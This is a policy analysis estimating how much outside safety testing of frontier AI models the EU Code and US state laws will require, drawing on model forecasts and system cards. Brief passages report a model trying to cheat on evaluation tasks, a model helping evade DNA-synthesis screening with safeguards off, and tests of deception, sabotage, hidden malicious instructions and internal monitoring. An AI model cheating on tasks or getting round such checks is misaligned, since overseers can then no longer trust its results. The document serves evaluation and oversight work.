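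| Measure | First year of audits | Total by end of 2030 with 5 developers | Total by end of 2030 with 10 developers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 2026 | 25 | 50 |
| Illinois act, signed in 2026 | 2028 | 15 | 30 |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | 2030 | 5 | 10 |

The veto of SB 1047 therefore removed the 10 to 20 audits for 2026 and 2027. Dropping the audit duty from SB 53 did not lower the total in this calculation, because Illinois's duty will start two years earlier than SB 53's would have and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers are unlikely to leave these markets to avoid the rules. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

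Even an earlier start would have added little external evaluation, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check compliance and examine the developer's internal controls, but not to test a model.

Audits and evaluations may still compete for some staff. An Illinois auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet that condition with a few specialists and use its ordinary staff for the rest of the work, so only part of an audit's total hours should require scarce expertise.

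New York may follow Illinois in requiring outside audits. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill from May, would require an outside firm to check every year whether each large developer had complied with its framework. The matching bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), went to committee in July. From 2029, developers could use only firms that the state had accredited. One firm could probably examine a company once and write reports for both states, so a New York requirement would not necessarily double the number of audits. But accreditation could leave developers with fewer firms to choose from.

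### Federal pre-emption

No federal measure has displaced the state laws so far. A federal law could pre-empt, or override, SB 53, but Congress has not passed one. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), but an order cannot repeal a state statute. A draft House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Those four companies would need eight audits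 a year in total, compared with four under the Illinois act, so pre-emption could increase demand for auditors. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A Senate draft that would also override state AI laws followed in September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). After the November midterms, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

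### Whether disclosure leads to more testing

Customers, journalists and competitors can read a transparency report that names no outside testers. If the model later caused serious harm, the victims' lawyers could cite that report as evidence of carelessness. These reputational and legal pressures are likely to indirectly create some demand for external evaluations.

Disclosure requirements probably have little effect on the leading developers. California's legislators found that the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and several had outsiders test their models before SB 53 took effect. Disclosure could have more effect on companies that do little outside testing, but they may be the least sensitive to criticism.

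Developers can also comply at little cost, because neither law sets a unit for the "extent" of involvement and a short engagement on one risk is enough to name an outside evaluator. The disclosure requirements may therefore increase the number of companies reporting some outside testing more than they increase the amount of testing. They could even discourage some outside testing. Large developers must summarise the results of assessments made under their frameworks, so a company that feared a bad result might keep outside testers out of the formal assessment.

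The state laws' effect on outside testing will be hard to measure. SB 53 took effect five months after the EU's duties for systemic-risk models, and many of the same companies fall under both. A rise in outside testing during 2026 could come from either, or from developers becoming more cautious as their models become more capable. Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, offer a cleaner comparison. If Meta has models above California's threshold, its use of outside testers before and after January 2026 would be more informative than a signatory's, though it could have changed its practice for other reasons.

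A sensible starting assumption is that the state laws lead to no additional testing by signatories, because the work they commission under the Code also gives them something to report in California and New York. A generous upper assumption is one extra engagement a year for each large frontier developer. With five to ten developers, that would be five to ten engagements a year, probably short and covering a single risk.

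## How many developers and models the rules cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) project that developers will have released 103 to 306 models (median 165) above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They expect 45 to 148 of those models (median 81) to exceed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

These are running worldwide totals, and most of the models in them will never need an outside evaluator. Companies that have signed the Code will probably release about 10 to 25 new models a year that do need one, not counting major updates. Five to seven companies will probably release nearly all of these models.

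### How the forecast works

Kumar and Manning forecast the supply of computing power first, then the number of models, because they expect that supply to limit how many large models companies can train. Their historical data cover 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates how much computation went into training each model.

1. Project the computing power used for AI. Training computation in the database grew 6.3 times a year, while a forecast by Romeo Dean put the growth of all AI computing at 3.4 times. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produces about 4.1 times a year.
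2. Allot part of it to training. They assume that 40% goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for customers, experiments and other uses.
3. Set the size of the year's largest model, which takes between 5% and 50% of all training computation.
4. Divide the training computation among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models within a factor of ten of the largest take about 90% of it, the next tenfold band takes about 9%, and so on down.
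5. Draw models at random in each band until they have used up that band's computation, then count how many exceed each threshold.

They repeat the process 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the spread of results gives the intervals.

The third step has a large effect on the forecast. In the paper's example, each tenfold band has room for about 56 models if the largest model takes 5% of training computation, but about five if it takes 50%. Past shares are a poor guide, since the largest model's share was 46% in 2020 and 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train models at the largest scale, so they assigned small shares a higher probability, which raises the forecast.

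### New models per year

Evaluators need to know how many new models arrive each year, which is the difference between one year's total and the next. The forecast starts at the end of 2024, with medians of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and zero above 10^26.

| Year | Total above 10^25 | New that year | Total above 10^26 | New that year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 45 | 45 − 23 = 22 | 7 | 7 − 0 = 7 |
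| 2026 | 77 | 77 − 45 = 32 | 24 | 24 − 7 = 17 |
| 2027 | 117 | 117 − 77 = 40 | 47 | 47 − 24 = 23 |
| 2028 | 165 | 165 − 117 = 48 | 81 | 81 − 47 = 34 |

The same subtraction at the two ends of the interval gives 25 to 82 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027, and 27 to 105 in 2028. These ranges are rough, because a simulation with a low total in one year may have an ordinary number of new models in the next. The difference between two years' 5th percentiles is therefore not the 5th percentile for new models. The medians have the same problem to a lesser degree.

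The number of new models rises every year, but the growth rate of the running total falls from 96% in 2025 to 41% in 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff would fall further behind each year, though more slowly than if the total kept doubling.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also estimate how many models released each year are within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far. Their median estimate stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, but the 90% intervals start at 6 or 7 and reach as high as 35.

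A simplified version of their model shows why this number barely changes. Let T be the year's total training computation and s the largest model's share of it. Models within a factor of ten of the largest together receive about 0.9T. Their sizes run from sT/10 to sT, with a typical size (the geometric mean) of about sT/3.16. Dividing 0.9T by that size gives roughly 2.8/s models. T cancels out, so extra computing power makes the models near the frontier bigger but not more numerous. With s at 16%, the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives 18 models, slightly more than the full simulation.

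The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows as the frontier moves further past it, because more models then fall between the two. These smaller models are the most likely to qualify for the Code's exemption for similarly safe or safer models. Demand for external evaluation should therefore follow the fairly stable number of models near the frontier more closely than the rising number above 10^25 FLOP, though not exactly, since some smaller models will not qualify.

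The stable number may also be somewhat too low. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to past years, it gave a median of nine models within a factor of ten of the frontier for each of 2021, 2022 and 2023, but the database contained 19, 16 and 11 such models in those years.

### Why the medians are lower bounds

Epoch AI's database of notable models includes only those that are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically significant, so it leaves out many models. Kumar and Manning therefore regard their medians as lower bounds on the true number. Nearly every model close to the frontier meets at least one criterion, so the undercount is worst for models far below the frontier. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals reflect uncertainty about the inputs and do not explicitly account for the missing models.

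Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by then, but only 156 of them counted as notable. That threshold was several thousand times below the largest training runs of 2025. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from about 10^27 FLOP in late 2026, the EU's threshold will be about as far below them by the end of 2028 as 10^23 FLOP was in 2025. A count of notable models could then miss roughly half of the new models above the EU's threshold. The missing models would mostly be the weakest, so including them would raise the number of models far more than the demand for evaluators.

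Kumar and Manning tested how much the forecast depends on their choices. The table shows how those choices change the projected number of models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

| Change to the inputs | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 165 | 103–306 |
| All shares for the largest model from 5% to 50% equally likely | 137 | 88–287 |
| Equal weight on the two growth rates | 195 | 115–363 |
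| Training takes 70% to 90% of computing power | 221 | 132–380 |
| Smaller models take a much larger share of training | 359 | 205–637 |

The last change, a rough correction for the missing models, more than doubles the median. The paper prints the same numbers for the 70–90% case and for a milder version of this correction, apparently because of a copying error. The numbers probably belong to the 70–90% case, because the estimate for 2024 also doubles, as one would expect if more than twice as much computing power went to training.

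### How the forecast has held up

Kumar and Manning report that their 90% intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023. This is weak support for the forecast, because they fitted the model to data from those same years. They also forecast 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the observed 24, but they had set the size of the largest 2024 model to match the real one.

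Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP provides a better test. Its newest entries date from May 2025, and it names 33 models and another 22 that might have passed the threshold. The count rose from 24 to 33 in about five months, which implies roughly 22 new models a year, the same as the forecast for 2025. The match is partly luck, since Epoch AI sometimes adds older models late. Many developers also don't disclose their training computation, and when Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores, the results were off by an average factor of 2.2.

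The forecast looks less certain at 10^26 FLOP. Only two models on the list exceed that level, xAI's Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. xAI's Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A total of three models at the end of 2025 would be at the bottom of the forecast range of 3 to 11, although OpenAI or Google may have trained others without disclosing their training compute.

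For 2026, the evidence is indirect but mostly supports the forecast. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that "tens of models" would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months, which fits the forecast of 32 new models. In late November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He was arguing that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 was too low, so he had a reason to stress how far leading models exceed it. But the forecast also has about two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026.

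Computing power has grown at close to the assumed rate. Dean got 3.4-fold annual growth by multiplying a 2.25-fold increase in the world's AI computing power by a 1.5-fold increase in the share of it used for AI. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives 3.9, near the forecast's 4.1. The 1.5 is less reliable, because a share cannot keep rising by half every year.

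The largest training runs have grown faster, by a factor of five a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that continues, the largest model will use a growing share of all training computation, leaving enough for fewer models of similar size. The forecast assumes the opposite, so its count of models near the frontier could be too high.

In May 2025, Epoch AI published a forecast based on investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for almost the same date is 24. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They differ more on models near the frontier. Epoch AI expected the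 annual number of these to grow by 11% a year, reaching 11 by 2030. This implies about seven in 2026, half of Kumar and Manning's figure.

### Providers with systemic-risk models

The best source for P would be an official list of systemic-risk models. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, while protecting confidential business information, but the Commission does not appear to have published it yet. The Commission should know the number, since providers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model.

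Epoch AI's list is a reasonable substitute. The following count comes from grouping its 33 models by developer and comparing the developers' names with the Commission's list of signatories.

| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Signed the Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | Yes |
| xAI | 2 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | 2 | Yes |
| Meta | 2 | No |
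| Inflection AI | 2 | No |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | No |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 1 each | No |

Five signatories therefore had at least one model above the threshold by mid-2025, and they had trained 23 of the 33 models. Amazon and Microsoft have also signed and could have trained such a model since. Both are among the five companies that together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of the other signatories are much smaller, although one or two, such as Cohere or IBM, could have a qualifying model. Five to seven is a reasonable estimate of P for signatories.

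The number of non-signatories is less certain. The table has seven, but a company has no obligations under the AI Act for a model it doesn't place on the EU market, and some of these models are old. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page states that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the Code. If five to seven signatories are a majority, there are at most four to six relevant non-signatories. Meta is the most likely one, and some Chinese developers may also qualify.

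P could also change without any company training a new model. The Commission can raise the compute threshold, which would remove smaller providers, and Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments have urged it to update the figure. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and according to the Commission, the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. As smaller models become more capable, designation could add companies that a compute-based count leaves out.

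### Large frontier developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) very probably all count as large frontier developers under the California and New York laws, and there may be others. Epoch AI tracks these five as the leading AI developers and estimates how much computing power each uses. Grok-3 and Grok 4 put SpaceXAI above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Claude Opus 4 probably does the same for Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Meta have not published comparable figures, but given their computing power, it would be surprising if they had stayed below a threshold that a competitor passed in February 2025.

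All five should exceed the revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each earn far more than that, and SpaceXAI must count the revenue of its affiliates, including SpaceX.

Amazon and Microsoft would easily pass the revenue test and may also have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Alibaba and ByteDance have the revenue too, but Chinese companies have less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Including all four would bring the total to nine. This supports the working assumption of five to ten developers, though the true number is probably nearer five.

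### How often developers release models

The table counts the five signatories' releases from June 2024 to May 2025, based on Epoch AI's list. It leaves out three video models, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, because it is unclear whether the AI Act treats video generators as general-purpose models.

| Developer | New most capable model | Other models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
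| OpenAI | o1, o3 | GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | – |
| xAI | Grok-2, Grok-3 | – |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | – |

The five companies released 13 models, an average of 2.6 each, and ten of these were the developer's most capable model at the time. Deciding which models were the most capable takes some judgement. For example, GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model, but o1 was better at hard reasoning problems.

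The releases were also clustered. Nine of the 13 models came out between February and May 2025, with four companies each releasing one in February. Evaluators with enough staff for 13 models spread evenly over a year could still have been badly short-staffed that month.

The table leaves out two kinds of release. OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably fall below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, counting only their own training. Epoch AI also doesn't list upgraded versions of a model separately. Anthropic released a noticeably better Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in October 2024, and the list has one entry for both versions.

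The pace does not seem to have slowed since. By November 2026, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's capabilities index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had only reached GPT-4.5 in February 2025, though version numbers are a poor measure because companies choose them partly for marketing. Capabilities have also advanced faster. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six points a year for models without this ability (Epoch AI). Faster progress makes it harder for a developer to argue that its newest model is no riskier than the last.

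### From models to releases that need outside evaluation

Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 40 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027. Signatories trained 20 of the 33 non-video models on Epoch AI's list. If the estimate is right and that proportion holds, signatories will train about 24 of the 40 (40 × 20/33). If 10 in every 13 of those are again their developer's most capable model, about 19 will be new top models, which can rarely qualify as similarly safe or safer on every risk.

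A low estimate is ten new models a year, the number of new top models in 2024–25. A high estimate counts all 24 models and assumes that none qualifies for the exemption on every risk. With five providers, R would then be between two and about five new models per provider a year. If Amazon and Microsoft join without changing the total number of models, P rises to seven and R falls in proportion.

Both estimates leave out updates, which is the main reason a count of training runs can be too low. Epoch AI's forecast counts the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason. A signatory that made the same kind of change would almost certainly have to assess the model again. One such upgrade for each new top model would add 10 to 19 releases a year.

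The calculation should use a lower K for these upgrades than for new models, because some earlier results will still apply. Kumar and Manning add that the rules could also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Their forecast doesn't count these companies, most of which are probably too small to make the kind of change that would bring them under the rules.

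## What published system cards show about outside testing

Developers already bring in outside testers for some models, and their system cards are the main public record of this testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the broadest count. It mapped every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to an evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal.

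The other 32% comes to about 166 evaluations, or 2.2 per card, compared with about 4.7 internal evaluations per card. This is an upper limit on external evaluations, because the 32% could include joint work by developers and outsiders, or tests whose evaluator is unclear.

### Tests, engagements and borrowed benchmarks

The 166 evaluations are single tests, so they overstate the number of engagements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, shows how large the difference can be. Five outside organisations appear in it, and they ran at least 14 tests:

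- SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran six.
- Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, ran three.
- The UK AI Security Institute ran three.
- Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, ran one.
- Gray Swan, which builds tools for attacking AI systems, ran one.

Apollo's single test used six simulated environments, so someone else could count it as six. At 2.8 tests per organisation, the study's 166 outside evaluations would amount to about 59 engagements, or 0.8 per card. Astra may be unusual, since OpenAI considers it the most capable model it has broadly released. If each outside organisation typically runs only one test per model, the average could be as high as 2.2 engagements per card.

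A test that a developer runs using an outside organization's questions or data is also easy to mistake for an external evaluation. The Astra card reports two results on SecureBio's virology questions. OpenAI ran 322 of them itself and reported a score of 55.8%, and SecureBio ran its own version and reported 57.8% after excluding refusals. Only SecureBio's run is an external evaluation. OpenAI also did the testing itself when it used a test developed by Dyno Therapeutics and unpublished laboratory data from Velocity Bio.

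A test's name doesn't always show who ran it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of "Sequitur Research's exploratory lab automation evaluation", which measures how much simulated laboratory work the model can do alone. Judging by the name alone, Sequitur may have run the test or only designed it.

### Who pays the evaluators

According to the ICML study, few outside evaluators are publicly visible, and the same organisations assess models for several developers. Developers fund some of the evaluators that assess their models. Most evaluator funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The study covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose.

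This concentration makes outside testing more fragile than you would expect from the number of evaluators. If one large funder withdrew, several evaluators could lose staff at once, which would affect testing for several developers.

Developers also differ in whether they pay outside evaluators. Google DeepMind pays them for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Unpaid work protects an evaluator from financial pressure, but it also means that extra demand from developers brings in no money to hire more testers.

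### The position in November 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' practices with the Code's provisions on external evaluation. It used published documents and the companies' survey answers. In the table, a "helpful-only" model is a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Risks covered | Longest access | Deepest access |
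|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named | Biological, chemical, cyber, loss of control, safeguards | 2–3 weeks | Helpful-only model |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Misaligned behaviour | – | Pre-release versions |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Used but not named | Weapons, cyber, autonomous systems, societal risk | 3–5 weeks | Safety filters off |
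| xAI, Grok-4 | Used but not named | – | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only model |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | "General safety issues", scheming, cyber | – | Helpful-only model |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | – | – | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | – | – | – |

The table lists 12 outside testers across eight models, an average of 1.5 per model, but nine of the 12 worked on GPT-5, so almost no developer is close to the average. OpenAI's count is higher than Google's partly because Google did not name the outside testers it used for four kinds of risk.

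"None mentioned" is weaker evidence than a statement that no outsider tested the model. For Meta, it is still a baseline for measuring the effect of California's disclosure duty, because Llama 4 came out before the duty took effect.

The institute learned about xAI's outside testing from the survey, so a count based only on system cards could have missed it. But companies choose what to report in a survey, and the institute could not check most of what they reported.

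### Outside testing in 2026

The next table lists individual engagements from 2026, based on the cards' summaries and the testers' own accounts. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

| Model and developer | Outside tester | Subject | Time allowed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Misaligned behaviour, monitoring | – | Model's written reasoning |
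| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Apollo Research | Deception, sabotage | 3 days | Near-final version, with written reasoning for 2 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | SecureBio | Biological risks | – | Helpful-only, pre-release and safeguarded versions |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Irregular | Cyber offence | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Gray Swan | Resistance to hidden malicious instructions | – | Version with safeguards on |
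| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | SecureBio | Biological risks | 18 days | Versions with and without safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | METR | AI research ability | 10 business days | Visible reasoning, internal test scores, staff interview |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber offence | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | Not named in summary | AI research ability | – | – |

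All three documented periods are shorter than the 20 business days that are suitable in most cases under the Code. SecureBio had the longest, with 15 weekdays between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

Each row counts as one engagement, but the work involved varies greatly. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests itself. This is closer to reviewing a company's evidence than to testing a model from scratch, though METR could draw on what it knew about earlier models.

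SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an engagement with more testing and a second round. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the outer layer of safeguards switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA-synthesis screening, the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio finished its report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later. Estimates of staff time should allow for repeat tests, because developers will often change a model after a bad result.

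### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic used METR for its main releases of 2026. In June, it reported that METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5 agreed with its own view of the model's ability to do AI research, and it reported a similar result for Mythos 5.1. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, mentions only "external testing" on this subject. That may be enough to describe the extent of outside involvement under the state laws, but readers could not tell from it whether the tester was qualified.

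The UK AI Security Institute is now less certain to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time with its next top model. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. Kelly also noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month.

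If the two companies continue this way, other evaluators will have to replace some of the institute's work. Private and non-profit testers would then have more to do even if the total amount of outside testing stayed the same. Apollo also tested Astra for loss of control, so Astra would still have had an outside tester for that risk without the institute, but Apollo had only three days.

Anthropic has expanded a different kind of outside assessment. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators, and the company is in early talks with others, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic connects the change to its signing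 of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

This demand is voluntary, and much of it won't appear in a count of system cards because the evaluators examine the company's risks and decisions as well as individual models. It may also occupy METR staff who would otherwise test new releases.

There is less public evidence about Google's outside testing. Its safety framework provides for involving outsiders "where required or appropriate", so Google decides when to involve them unless a rule requires it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cyber offence, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory approach to misalignment. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Google for not naming Gemini 3's outside testers, arguing that known testers could at least confirm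 the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer. His request is reasonable because naming an organisation reveals little about a dangerous capability, though some government testers may prefer not to be named.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) reported assessments of all four risks that the Code specifies. The introduction presents these assessments as the company's own. The range of subjects in a card is therefore weak evidence of the value of K in the demand formula, because K counts only risks that need an outside tester.

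### How many outside assessments each risk gets

The Code's duty applies to each risk, so the number of organisations named in a card can mislead. The next table roughly sorts the named testers of three models by the Code's four risks. It counts tests for biological weapons under the wider weapons category, and tests of AI research ability, deception and sabotage under loss of control. It leaves out Gray Swan's work on Astra and the Microsoft team that tested GPT-5, because neither clearly fits one of the four risks.

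| Model | Testers counted | Weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Total assessments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| One evaluator per risk | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Astra has four outside assessments, the same number as a model with one evaluator for each risk, but two cover loss of control and none covers harmful manipulation. GPT-5 has more than twice as many, and none of those covers harmful manipulation either. A company can therefore commission many outside assessments and still need more under the Code.

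One of the Code's two exemptions may explain the gap in OpenAI's card, or an outsider may have tested for manipulation without appearing in the card. But if the gap is real and common, the Code would add the most new work on harmful manipulation. Few of the recurring evaluators specialise in it, judging by the tests they run.

The table also gives a first estimate of C, the number of risks assessed per engagement. The 14 engagements produced 16 assessments, an average of 1.1. Most testers specialise in one risk, and only the British and American government institutes covered two of the four. The opening example, in which each organisation covered two risks, was therefore optimistic. With C close to one, four assessments require nearly four contracts.

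The number of evaluators per risk, E, is less certain. Across all four risks, it averages 2.5 for GPT-5, 1 for Astra and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drop from GPT-5 to Astra, both OpenAI models, is weak evidence of a decline because the GPT-5 list includes survey answers and the Astra list does not. One evaluator per risk remains a sensible central assumption, with GPT-5's 2.5 as the upper case.

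### Which releases to include

An average per release also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. In between, it published three other safety documents: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26, and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on October 30.

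The six OpenAI engagements listed above average three per release if only the two main launches are counted, but 1.2 if all five documents are. Both averages are minimums, since other outsiders may have tested any of these models. The ICML study's average of 2.2 tests per card also depends on which documents are counted. If its 75 cards include many minor updates, a typical flagship model gets more outside testing than that average.

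Five safety documents in 11 weeks is also a much faster pace than the estimated two to five new models a year per provider. Some of these releases probably involve smaller or specialised models that qualify for the Code's exemption. If several do not qualify, R is too low for OpenAI.

### Tests that the cards leave out

Developers have considerable control over what the public learns about outside testing. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer confirmed that it used outside organisations but preferred not to name them. OpenAI answered that it reports outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant". It could therefore omit a test that it considered irrelevant or that a confidentiality agreement covered.

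Such agreements are common even when the results become public. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about it. The post still reported that the model tried to cheat on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. OpenAI evidently did not remove all unfavorable findings, but readers cannot tell whether it removed anything else. Anthropic could likewise review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, which METR then approved.

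System cards can also leave out outside contributors by mistake. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, and two days later added a note crediting the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) with contributing to a virology evaluation. Anyone who counted outside contributors on the first day would have missed CAIS.

These gaps mostly cause outside testing to be undercounted, though vague credits can cause overcounting, for example when a card mentions an organisation that only supplied the questions. Undercounting is probably the larger error for Google and xAI, which have withheld testers' names. Overcounting may matter as much for OpenAI, whose cards put outside work under separate headings.

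The AI Office sees much more than the public because it receives signatories' confidential Model Reports. For each of the four risks, it could publish yearly totals of external evaluations, exemptions and failed searches for evaluators, without naming any company. These totals would replace several of the rough estimates above, including the exempt share.

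## How many qualified testers there are and how much they complete

System cards and testers' own reports from 2026 name five private organisations that assessed a new frontier model for Anthropic or OpenAI: METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research, Irregular and Gray Swan. Together they completed at least nine such engagements, and the UK AI Security Institute completed at least two more. The five probably have the equivalent of 20 to 75 full-time testers, an estimate based on one published headcount and several assumptions. Each of the Code's four risks has at most two private testers with a documented engagement in 2026, so strict qualification rules could leave some risks with no private tester.

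### METR's staff and output

Only METR has published a headcount. An undated page on its site names 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to leadership and policy staff. Not all of the 25 technical staff test models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) lists 11 contributors to METR's latest capability tests of public models, eight of whom are among the 25. Two more of the 25 worked on METR's assessments of developers. At least ten of the 25, or 40%, have therefore done some testing or assessment this year. The true share is probably higher, because this count draws on only a few of METR's publications. The share of staff time spent on this work could still be lower, because the same people also do research.

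METR completed about 13 assessments in the year to November 2026, but only four of them concerned a new model before its release.

| Kind of work | Assessments | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| New model before release | Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 |
| Review of a developer's risk report | Four reviews for Anthropic | 4 |
| Attack on internal monitoring systems | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
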